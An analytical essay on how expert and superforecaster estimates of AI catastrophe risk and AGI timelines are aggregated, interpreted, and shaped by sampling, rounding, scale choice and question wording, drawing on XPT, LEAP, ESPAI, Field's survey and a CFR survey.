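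The geometric mean of odds suits a group whose members have all weighed the same evidence but misjudged its strength. If some people's odds are ten times too high and others' are ten times too low, multiplying the odds cancels these errors, whereas the overestimates would dominate an arithmetic mean. But a very small answer can greatly lower the geometric mean. Without the person who answered 0.0001 percent, the result would be 3.2 percent instead of 0.4 percent, and a single answer of exactly zero would make it zero.

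An analyst who uses the median treats the order of people's estimates as informative and ignores their distance from the middle. This protects the result from a few careless or insincere answers, but it also discards what a well-informed outlier knows.

Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, used a geometric mean to combine members' estimates of 10, 2 and 0.8 percent for an unintentional biological or chemical disaster into 2.6 percent. The arithmetic mean would have been 4.3 percent. For the XPT answers on AI, the arithmetic mean of the annual risks is 22 times the geometric mean. Anyone who quotes a single figure from such data is assuming something, perhaps without noticing, about why the forecasters disagree.

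### The argument that most possible worlds are low-risk

Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that people overestimate AI risk because they handle uncertainty badly. Bates entered the essay in a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation.

1. An AI catastrophe requires a chain of events. For example, developers must build systems that seek power against their makers' wishes, and people must then fail to contain them.
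2. The chance of catastrophe is the product of the chances of the steps, each on the supposition that the earlier ones have happened.
3. Nobody knows those chances, and informed people's estimates of a step can run from near zero to near certainty.
4. One very low chance makes the whole product very low. No other step can compensate, because a probability can't exceed 100 percent.
5. Most combinations of plausible values therefore give a low risk, and a few give a very high one. We probably live in a low-risk world.

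Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, then simulated 5,000 possible worlds, picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the answers together to get the risk of catastrophe. The risk was below 3 percent in about half of these worlds and 50 percent or more in about a twentieth. Bates's headline figure, the geometric mean of odds over all the worlds, was 1.6 percent. An estimate from the same survey that didn't allow for uncertainty was 18.7 percent.

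A smaller case shows that the mechanism is real. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and the probability of each step is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent, independently of the others. This gives eight equally likely combinations of probabilities.

| Steps with a 90 percent chance | Number of worlds | Risk in each (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9 |
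| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Seven of the eight worlds have a risk below 10 percent, as Bates's argument implies, but it doesn't follow that the probability of catastrophe is low. A person who doesn't know which world is real has to count all eight, weighting each by its chance of being real, which gives the arithmetic mean of 12.5 percent. An insurer who set prices based on the risk in the typical world would lose money on average.

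The simple calculation also gives this mean, because multiplying the three steps' average chances of 50 percent gives 12.5 percent. When the steps are independent, uncertainty about them skews the distribution but doesn't lower its mean. In Bates's own simulations, the arithmetic mean was close to 10 percent, about six times the headline figure.

Bates cares more about the distribution than about which average to use, and the argument about the distribution is stronger. If most of the risk is in a minority of possible worlds, finding out whether ours is one of them is valuable. In the three-step case, learning the true chance of a single step would either lower the risk to 2.5 percent or raise it to 22.5 percent. In the simulations, one of the most informative steps was whether people could stop a misbehaving AI from gaining power over everyone.

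The simulated worlds also mix different people's answers as though the answers were unrelated. In the XPT, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear war and biological risk too. If people's answers to the separate steps are similarly linked, worlds that combine high and low answers are rarer than Bates supposes. With the three steps fully linked, half the worlds would have a risk of 72.9 percent and half a risk of 0.1 percent, for a mean of 36.5 percent.

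### A choice that depends on the average

The choice of average can determine which decision is best. Suppose the same five forecasters, at 0.0001, 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 percent, are estimating the chance of a disaster that would cost $100 million, and a $4 million safeguard would prevent it completely. The safeguard lowers a buyer's expected cost if the chance of disaster is above 4 percent.

A buyer who relies on the median of 1 percent expects to lose $1 million without the safeguard and declines it. A buyer who relies on the mean expects to lose $12.2 million and buys it. Three of the five forecasters would decline it. Yet if each of the five is equally likely to be right, buying is clearly better, even though it would waste money if any of those three were right.

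The decision to buy depends almost entirely on the forecaster at 50 percent. The other four average 2.8 percent, and at that probability the safeguard isn't worth its price. But if those four share the remaining weight equally, a 2.6 percent chance that the forecaster at 50 is right is enough to bring the overall probability up to 4 percent. In practice, the choice depends on whether anyone can justify a weight of 2.6 percent rather than, say, 0.1 percent.

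### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that all of them fail for extinction from AI. Past frequencies don't help, because nothing similar has happened. There is also no well-tested theory, like the physics that lets astronomers estimate the danger from large asteroids by studying small ones. The third way is personal judgement, which could still earn trust through a good record on other questions.

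Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show whose estimates of rare events are more accurate. If one forecaster always gives the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent, the second exaggerates every one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common logarithmic scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster would score higher.

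The calculation is less damaging to high estimates than to low ones. Under its formula, the number of forecasts needed falls with the fourth power of the floor, so exposing a forecaster who never went below 10 percent would take around ten thousand. That is still too many for one person, but large tournaments collect forecasts on that scale. It remains doubtful that skill at forecasting elections, for example, carries over to extinction. The pseudonymous blogger titotal raises a similar worry about data in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend fitted to deaths from AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk, but it would describe today's systems, not the future ones people fear.

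Their conclusion is about legitimacy as much as accuracy. They accept forecasts of extinction as academic work, but say that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a number it can't explain to them. They prefer policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on the economy. Narayanan also co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which mostly collects forecasts of that sort.

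One reply is that a government relies on an estimate even if it doesn't write one down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that officials who debate these risks already assume they are big enough to matter, and that stated numbers at least let people see where they differ. Narayanan and Kapoor also make an assumption about the risk when they say that restrictions on AI development "are likely to increase x-risk". A reader objected in a comment on the essay that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions, it is also too uncertain to support that claim. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that whoever wants to limit freedom bears the burden of proof, a political principle that forecasts can't confirm or refute.

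Some choices are also the same across most of the range of estimates. When the XPT's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share, although their median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. For a measure with small drawbacks, it may be enough to know that the risk is above one in ten thousand. Unreliable estimates do the most harm when a measure has large drawbacks and the estimates fall on both sides of the point where it becomes worthwhile. A pause in AI development may well be such a case.

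Another reader of the essay raised a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. A forecast of extinction depends partly on what the forecaster expects people to do about the danger. Some XPT teams argued for low estimates because they expected regulation to work. If a government decided not to regulate because of those estimates, it would remove one of the reasons for them.

### The forecasts in 2026

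Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, LEAP's experts estimated the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, as the XPT defined it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median estimate for two scenarios, one in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow and one in which it is rapid.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow (percent) | If progress is rapid (percent) |
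|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08 | 1 |
| By 2050 | 1 | 5 |
| By 2100 | 2 | 10 |

The figures for 2100 are close to the XPT medians of 2.13 percent for superforecasters and 12 percent for AI experts. This similarity doesn't show that opinion has stayed the same, because the earlier forecasts did not assume any particular rate of progress and came from different people. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30 percent if it is slow. In their written reasons, forecasters disagreed over whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.

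The panel also forecast those smaller disasters, and the usual order of the groups reversed. The median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. If such an event happens by 2050, both experts and superforecasters thought there was a one in four chance of it happening by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Those dates are soon enough to test people's judgement about harm from AI directly, although 50 deaths are far fewer than the roughly 800 million that would count as a catastrophe.

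## Whether experts form two camps or one wide spread

In the XPT, the median AI expert thought extinction from AI by 2100 eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did, but the two groups' answers overlapped along most of the scale. A large gap between medians therefore doesn't show that experts form two camps like the halves of the invented panel C, whose members put the chance of the same event at either 1 or 60 percent. If experts form one wide spread instead, any border between optimists and pessimists is arbitrary, and most experts disagree only slightly with those whose estimates are nearest their own.

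### How to recognise two camps

A distribution of answers is bimodal if it has two peaks with a valley between them. Dispersion is how far apart the answers lie, and it can be large with or without a valley. A distribution is skewed if one tail is longer than the other. The answers in Panel B range from 0.1 to 90 percent, so they are widely dispersed. They are also skewed, because most are low and a few are much higher, but they have no second peak. Polarisation is a stronger condition than bimodality. In a polarised profession, people who agree on one question also agree on others, and their views are far from those of the opposing side. Experts who formed two groups on timelines but grouped differently on every other question would be bimodal on timelines without being polarised.

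The dip test measures how far a set of answers is from having a single peak. It uses the cumulative curve, which shows the share of answers at or below each value. When answers have one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the actual curve and the closest curve of that shape. Statisticians judge whether a dip is too large to be due to chance by comparing it with the dips in random samples of the same size from a flat distribution, which is on the borderline between one peak and two.

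In panel C, the cumulative curve jumps by four-ninths at 1 percent and again at 60 percent. The cumulative curve of a distribution with a single peak can jump only once, at the peak. At the other jump, the closest fit passes through the midpoint and misses by two-ninths. The dip is therefore 0.22, close to the maximum possible of 0.25. Panel B's dip is 0.06, the lowest possible with nine answers.

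Another approach is to compare how well a single bell curve and a mixture of two bell curves fit the answers. The single curve has two adjustable numbers, its centre and width, while the mixture has five: two centres, two widths and the share of people in one of the groups. The mixture always fits at least as well, so researchers penalise it for its three extra numbers. The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for doing this, favours a mixture fitted to 111 answers only if it makes those answers more than about 1,200 times as probable as the single curve does.

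Even if experts form two groups, the distribution of their views may have only one peak. Two equal groups with the same bell-shaped spread produce two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Two curves may also fit a skewed distribution better than one, even when there is only one group, because the second curve covers the long tail.

### Peaks that don't come from camps

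Survey respondents tend to give round numbers such as 0, 5, 10 and 50, a pattern statisticians call heaping. Even if experts' opinions thinned out steadily from zero upward, their answers would cluster at these numbers if each expert rounded to the nearest one.

| Real opinion (percent) | People | People per percentage point | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 40 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 15 to 35 | 28 | 1.4 | 25 |
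| 35 to 70 | 32 | 0.9 | 50 |

A chart of the answers has peaks at 10 and 50 and a valley at 25, although the underlying opinions have neither a valley nor a second peak. The dip test would also wrongly indicate more than one peak, because these answers have a dip of at least 0.16, while samples of 100 draws from a flat distribution exceed about 0.05 only one time in twenty. Analysts can guard against this error by spreading each round answer over the range of opinions it probably stands for and checking whether the valley remains. Answers of 50 need particular care because some people may give that number when they have no idea.

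The choice of scale can also create or remove a peak. Here are 100 invented estimates of a small risk.

| Estimate (percent) | People |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 20 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 8 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 6 |
| 1 to 10 | 36 |
| 10 to 100 | 20 |

A logarithmic chart that gives each row the same width has two peaks, one around a few thousandths of a percent and the other between 1 and 10 percent. On a linear chart with bars ten points wide, the first bar combines the first five rows and holds 80 people. If the other 20 thin out toward the high end, the linear chart has one peak at the low end and a tail.

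The reverse can happen with the logarithm of the odds, which stretches out distances near 0 and 100 percent. Suppose opinions form a single bell curve on that scale, centred on even odds, with a standard deviation of 3 (a factor of 20 in the odds). On an ordinary percentage scale, 23 percent of people would give estimates below 10 percent and another 23 percent would give estimates above 90 percent, with only 11 percent of people between 40 and 60 percent. So a reader needs to know whether the peaks appear on more than one reasonable scale.

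Combining responses from separately recruited groups can also produce two peaks. If a researcher surveys 50 people from a workshop on AI catastrophe and 50 authors from a general machine-learning conference, the peaks may reflect real differences in opinion, but their relative heights depend on how many people were surveyed from each group. With 500 conference authors, the workshop's peak might shrink to a bump in the tail.

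### Field's tool and agent viewpoints

This problem affects the most explicit claim that AI experts fall into two groups. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that they cluster into two viewpoints, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, but the list also included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and researchers from the AI safety fellowship in Cambridge where Field did the work. Field's percentages imply that the sample included only seven or eight safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship.

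Field used a language model to extract common objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI experts, then turned the objections into nine statements for respondents to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first three statements below belong to the tool viewpoint and the last two to the agent viewpoint.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree (percent) | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
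|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

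People who agreed with one tool statement tended to agree with the others and to want AGI built sooner. Field drew a network of these correlations, including only those that were statistically significant and at least 0.25.

The network shows that beliefs go together, but not whether experts form two camps. Height and weight are strongly correlated, yet people don't divide into a tall, heavy camp and a short, light one. Concern about AI could likewise vary smoothly from person to person, with most people in the middle, and still produce the same kind of network. Testing for camps would require looking at how people are distributed. For example, Field could reverse the statements that point the other way, add up each person's nine answers to get a score between 9 and 45, and check whether few people score in the middle.

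The published means and standard deviations aren't enough to distinguish two camps from one wide spread. Answers to the statement that AIs will be tools had a mean of 3.06 and a standard deviation of 1.07. Two camps, with half of respondents answering 2 and half answering 4, would give a standard deviation of 1.0. A single spread, with 40 percent answering 3, 20 percent each answering 2 and 4, and 10 percent each answering 1 and 5, would give 1.1.

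Many respondents would not fit neatly into either camp. Since 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements, one from each viewpoint. The two are consistent, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. Opinions on whether AIs might have welfare that people should care about barely correlated with the other beliefs, so the disagreements don't all fall along one axis.

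#### Familiarity with AI safety

Field also asked how well respondents knew eight technical terms, four of them from AI safety. Only 21 percent knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It means that agents with different goals tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew the term, 29 percent thought that future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41 percent of the rest. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those who knew that term, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of those less familiar.

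The fellowship's recruits account for some of this. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well, so the 15 percent of them who agreed with the off-switch statement were about four people. The safety researchers' average on that statement was so low that none of them can have agreed. If all seven of them knew the term, then about 21 percent of the others who knew it agreed. That is still only half of 41 percent, but it is based on fewer than twenty people.

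Familiarity was also a weak predictor of the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. For familiarity with instrumental convergence, the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.04 to −0.40.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature, but it is at least as plausible that people who are already worried go and read it. In an experiment within Field's survey, respondents read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the statements again. Three texts warned about technological risks, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. None of them clearly changed people's minds. Field sees this as a sign of robust worldviews, but only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, and people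 learn much less from a passage that takes under five minutes to read than from studying a field.

Field's survey supports the claim that experts' views on three questions tend to go together: whether AI can have goals, whether people can control it, and how dangerous it is. Supporting the stronger claim that experts form two camps would take a larger sample and an analysis of respondents' scores.

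### Optimists who take disaster seriously

The 2023 ESPAI question on the long-run outcomes of advanced AI asked each respondent for the probabilities of both good and bad outcomes, so the answers better show how much the two outlooks overlap. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and Grace and colleagues call them net optimists. Yet 48 percent of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, and 59 percent of net pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good ones.

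Multiplying the first two figures shows that about 33 percent of all respondents were optimists who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Since 58 percent of all respondents gave such outcomes at least that chance, more than half of those who did were optimists. About a third of respondents would therefore belong to both camps if experts were divided into those who expect AI to go well and those who think it could kill everyone.

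There could still be a camp of people who dismiss the danger. The other 52 percent of net optimists, or about 35 percent of all respondents, put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5 percent. The cross-tabulation can't show whether a dip in the distribution separates them from everyone else or they are just the lower part of a continuous range. Five percent is also a popular round number, so a small change in how people round could move many of them across the cut-off.

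### How recruitment changes the picture

In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the chance that humanity will go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Their median was 25 percent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 14 to 50 percent. The lowest answer was 5 percent, the same as the median for extremely bad outcomes in ESPAI. The questions differ, and permanent disempowerment could be much more likely than extinction, but the main reason for the gap is probably that few people who consider the danger negligible make a career of preventing it.

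The answers at the summit were most common between 20 and 29 percent, with a smaller cluster at 50 percent and above, including nine answers of 70 percent or more. The smaller cluster might be the start of a second peak, but there were only 59 answers, and people tend to round to 50 percent. Some respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One didn't count a future shaped by human preferences as disempowerment, even if humans as they are today had disappeared. Another asked how much control most people have over their lives now.

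The summit's respondents also estimated when there would be a 50 percent chance of AGI, defined as AI that can automate over 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Their median was 2033. Those who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates accounted for about 6 percent of the variance in risk estimates. The link would be strong if this community were divided between people who expect AGI early and fear it and people who expect it late and don't. With so few respondents, the true correlation could be anywhere from close to zero to about −0.48. It might also be stronger among experts in general, because this group was selected for its concern and gave dates only from 2027 to 2045, which leaves out most of the contrast between those two camps.

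#### Differences between professions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives little support to the common description of economists as sceptical about AI and employees of AI companies as bullish. It compared six pairs of professions on 68 forecasts and found 32 significant differences in the 408 comparisons, somewhat more than chance would usually produce if the comparisons were independent. But the forecasts come from only 14 questions, many with several dates and percentiles, so one chance difference in opinion can show up many times.

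According to the white paper, comparisons between subgroups have less statistical power. By a rough calculation, a test comparing 76 computer scientists with 76 people from industry would usually detect a difference if a random member of one group had a 63 percent chance of giving a higher forecast than a random member of the other. It would often miss smaller differences. So the professions may differ modestly, but the test would almost certainly have found a split in which most economists were on one side and most AI company staff on the other.

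Experts and superforecasters were also hard to tell apart. Their answers showed no significant difference in 69 percent of forecasts, while superforecasters predicted less progress in 26 percent and more in 4 percent. A randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster only about 55 percent of the time, ignoring ties. The two groups differed more on some questions. The median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20 percent of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, compared with 8 percent for the median superforecaster. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45 percent of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected only 25 percent. Their higher forecast for drugs is evidence that superforecasters were not simply a camp of AI sceptics.

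More recent results are similar. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median date for AGI was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each group surveyed expected the economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year.

Experts could still form camps, because professions that were all split the same way would have similar medians. But a person's profession would be a poor guide to their camp. The safety researchers in Field's survey look like an exception, with a mean of 1.57 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry. However, people often become safety researchers because they think AI is dangerous, while few become economists because of their opinion of AI.

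### Two peaks among foreign policy experts

The clearest reported case of bimodality comes from a survey of people who mostly don't do AI research. From April to June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, collected 362 responses from its members and those of partner institutes abroad. Brandt and Segal describe the answers to one question as bimodal in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Respondents used a slider from 0 to 100 to predict how widely the ability to build the most advanced AI systems will have spread by 2035. Answers from 46 percent of respondents fell on the side of the midpoint that meant it would stay concentrated, and answers from 54 percent fell on the side that meant it would spread. Only 10 percent answered between 40 and 60.

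Those figures show a dip in the middle of the distribution. If the 10 percent in the middle were evenly split, each ten-point stretch of the slider held an average of 10 percent of respondents on the concentrated side, 5 percent in the middle and 12 percent on the other side. A distribution with a single peak can't have this shape, and with so many answers, the dip is unlikely to be due to chance.

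It is less clear that the valley reflects two camps. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, labels one end of the slider "2-3 actors" and the other "dozens of actors", with no labels in between. If "dozens" is taken as 24, someone who expects eight developers might answer near the concentrated end, because eight is much closer to 3 than to 24. They might also answer near the middle, because eight is nearly three times 3 and a third of 24. Respondents who expected the same number of developers could therefore have put the slider in quite different places.

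A second slider, on how coherent international AI governance will be, suggests that the format alone doesn't push people to the ends. It also had labels only at the ends, but the answers formed one cluster, with a median of 29 out of 100 for coherence and a tail toward higher values. The questionnaire also asked respondents to choose the most likely line-up of leading AI developers in 2035. One option, an American and Chinese duopoly with several near-peer competitors, is close to a middle position. Comparing each person's choice with their answer on the first slider would show whether as few people hold middle views as that slider suggests.

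CFR attributes the split to incompatible views about scaling laws, the observed tendency of AI performance to improve reliably with more computing power, data and model size. If scaling laws hold, building the best systems should stay expensive and few organisations will be able to do it. If they don't, cheaper methods could let many more take part. This explanation is plausible, but the questionnaire didn't ask about scaling laws. Brandt and Segal also suggest that respondents may have understood the spread of AI capabilities differently. They report that respondents were not very confident in their forecasts, so someone who put the slider near one end may still have considered the opposite outcome quite likely.

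Age explains part of the pattern. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 percent forecast concentration, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 or over. But about a third of each group disagreed with the majority of their own age group, so pooling younger and older respondents can't fully explain the two peaks.

### Tests on individual answers

There seems to be no published dip test or comparison of mixture models for AI experts' forecasts. Field infers two groups from correlations between beliefs, and CFR infers them from the shape of a chart. The individual XPT answers are public. On a logarithmic scale, most of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 are spread fairly evenly from one in a thousand to near certainty, and two are far lower. This looks more like panel B than panel C, but about 30 answers are too few to rule out a shallow valley between two peaks.

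ESPAI's thousands of answers would allow a much stronger test. An analyst would need to correct for rounding, examine the answers as both percentages and log-odds, and analyze differently worded questions separately. If the distribution still showed a dip between two peaks, that would be good evidence of two groups, at least on that question.

LEAP could show whether the same people group together across questions, because its panelists answer so many of them. Its researchers plan to use clustering algorithms to look for schools of thought, but an algorithm set to find two clusters will return two even if the answers form a single bell curve. It would be more telling if groups based on forecasts about drugs and vehicles were also far apart on questions the algorithm hadn't used.

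## Answers that change with the wording of the question

In 2023, AI Impacts asked one group of researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked another group the same thing about every occupation. The first group's average forecast was a 50% chance by 2047, and the second group's was a 50% chance by 2116. Any median, spread or pair of peaks describes the answers to one question, and a question with nearly the same meaning can produce very different answers.

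A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by a question's wording or response format, when the versions ask about the same or nearly the same thing. Researchers usually test for one by having software randomly assign each person one version. The two groups then differ in knowledge, optimism and other traits only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. Asking everyone both versions is a poor test, because people who notice the similarity may adjust their second answer to fit their first.

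Suppose 800 people take a survey, with half seeing version A of a question and half seeing version B, and 40 percent say yes to A while 55 percent say yes to B. With groups of 400, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 7 points only one time in twenty, so the wording almost certainly accounts for most of the 15 points. The experiment can't show how many people the wording affected, or which version comes closer to what people would say after careful thought. The same 15-point gap could arise if 15 percent would say yes only to B, or if 30 percent would say yes only to B and 15 percent only to A.

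AI Impacts found in its early surveys that answers were sensitive to wording, and it has kept all the versions in later rounds.

### Every task and every occupation

The two milestones are high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns tasks, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns occupations. Grace and colleagues report the year in which the average forecast for each reached a 50 percent probability.

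| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the 2023 date by five times as much.

The gap also depends on the probability level. The average forecasts from 2023 gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, only ten years apart. With the same averaging method, Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts puts the 80 percent points at 2110 and 2843. Many respondents evidently thought that some occupations might not be automated for centuries, if ever, and this affects the averages most at high probabilities.

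Grace and colleagues also estimated indirectly when AI would reach human-level performance. They asked respondents how much of the progress needed to reach human level in their own area of AI had happened since they started working in it, then assumed that the rest would come at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the HLMI question and far from the 93 years from the FAOL question. But it isn't an independent check on either, because a forecast for one area is little evidence of when the last area will reach human level.

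### Supplying the year or supplying the probability

AI Impacts also varied the format of every timeline question. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say how many years it will be until a milestone becomes 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. In the fixed-years format, they give the probability that it will happen within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent sees one format throughout.

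Whether people are asked for years or for probabilities, the question covers the same event and the same curve of probability against time, so the difference in their answers is a purer framing effect than the difference between tasks and occupations. In 2023, people who supplied years gave HLMI even odds within 17 years, while people who supplied probabilities gave it even odds within 34 years. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

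The raw medians in Adamczewski's reanalysis allow a comparison of all four combinations at a single point, 20 years after the survey.

| Milestone | What respondents supplied | Median chance within 20 years (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Years | 50 |
| HLMI | Probabilities | 30 |
| FAOL | Years | Under 10 |
| FAOL | Probabilities | 2 |

The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the median respondent expected it to take 40 years to reach even a 10 percent chance, so the median at 20 years must be below 10 percent. Depending on which version of the survey the software picked, a typical researcher thought that machines able to do everything by 2043 were either about as likely as not or very unlikely.

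The format probably affects answers because people take the numbers in the question as a guide. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may spread a moderate amount of probability across them, which is consistent with the median answers of 10, 30 and 50 percent. Naming a year for 90 percent, by contrast, requires assuming that the milestone will eventually become very likely. A few people who doubted this seem to have typed enormous numbers, since the mean answer for a 50 percent chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, and they weight the two equally.

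### Whether researchers have a date in mind

The steps below form a tempting argument that AI researchers have no real opinion about when machines will surpass people.

1. HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event.
2. The people who answered the two questions were comparable.
3. Their answers differ by decades.
4. Comparable people with settled beliefs about the date of an event would give similar dates for two descriptions of it.
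5. So the answers don't express settled beliefs about a date.

The second premise is the safest. The software assigned the questions at random, very few people dropped out, and on average 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. The third premise holds too, although the size of the gap varies with the method. Among people who supplied years, the median wait for a 50 percent chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. This 50-year gap doesn't depend on fitted curves or averaging.

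The first premise is more contentious. Taken literally, the definitions don't allow FAOL to come much later than HLMI. Machines that can do every task can do all the tasks in any job, including the task of deciding what to do next. HLMI might even come later than FAOL, because it covers things that nobody does for a living. The respondents' answers are therefore in the wrong order as well as far apart.

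But respondents may not have taken the definitions literally. "Task" may suggest something short and well defined, like a benchmark problem, while "occupation" suggests years of messy work with colleagues and customers. Grace and colleagues also mention the possibility that respondents thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or that they forecast when employers would replace workers, despite an instruction to consider only feasibility. If so, each group could have had a firm belief about a different event. The gap would then reflect ambiguity in the questions, and neither 2047 nor 2116 would be a forecast of exactly what the question defined.

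The questions also differed in that only the HLMI one told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Fear of war or economic collapse could have led to later FAOL dates, but it would have to be very large to explain the gap. By 2051, the average forecast was a little over 50 percent for HLMI but only 20 percent for FAOL. If the two groups' beliefs were otherwise identical and a disruption would stop progress for good, respondents would have had to expect, on average, at least a 60 percent chance of such a disruption within 28 years. That would be a surprising belief, and it seems unlikely that it would show up only because a question about jobs left out a clause.

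Question order is a better candidate explanation. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were in computer and mathematical work, followed by the sciences. Respondents therefore had a particularly difficult job in mind, often one close to their own, when they reached the main question. The HLMI question covers the same work but doesn't prompt anyone to picture it. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking some people about HLMI after the same questions about occupations.

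Even if question order explained the gap, the forecasts still wouldn't reflect a settled date. If thinking about five jobs can move someone's forecast by decades, the forecast wasn't very firm. The difference between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats also suggests that forecasts are unstable, though the effect is smaller, a factor of two in the waiting time. This evidence doesn't depend on the first premise, since both formats concern the same milestone.

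The fourth premise is sound for people who already have a date in mind, but people without one may still have other settled beliefs about AI. A researcher may be sure that progress has sped up, or that surgeons will be automated later than truck drivers, and still have to invent a year when a survey asks for one. Between 2022 and 2023, the average date moved earlier by 13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL. In all three surveys, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI sooner than those with first degrees from North America. Answers made up entirely on the spot would be unlikely to show such consistent patterns. So the argument supports a narrower conclusion, that most respondents have a general sense of how fast AI is moving and convert it into a date in whatever way the question suggests.

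### Combining the versions

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two descriptions of one event and pools the answers. Because more people answered the HLMI question, he resamples the FAOL answers until the two count equally. He replaces the original curves, which often missed one of a respondent's three points, with flexible curves that pass through all three. He then takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean and shades the range containing the middle half of respondents.

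The pooled forecast reaches 20 percent in 2048, 50 percent in 2073 and 80 percent in 2103. For 2103, the middle half of respondents' probabilities range from 25 to 100 percent. The new curves make little difference, but the choice between median and mean matters a good deal. Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, and he is most confident about showing the range of answers. That range would probably surprise the respondents, since only 10 percent of those Grace and colleagues asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI.

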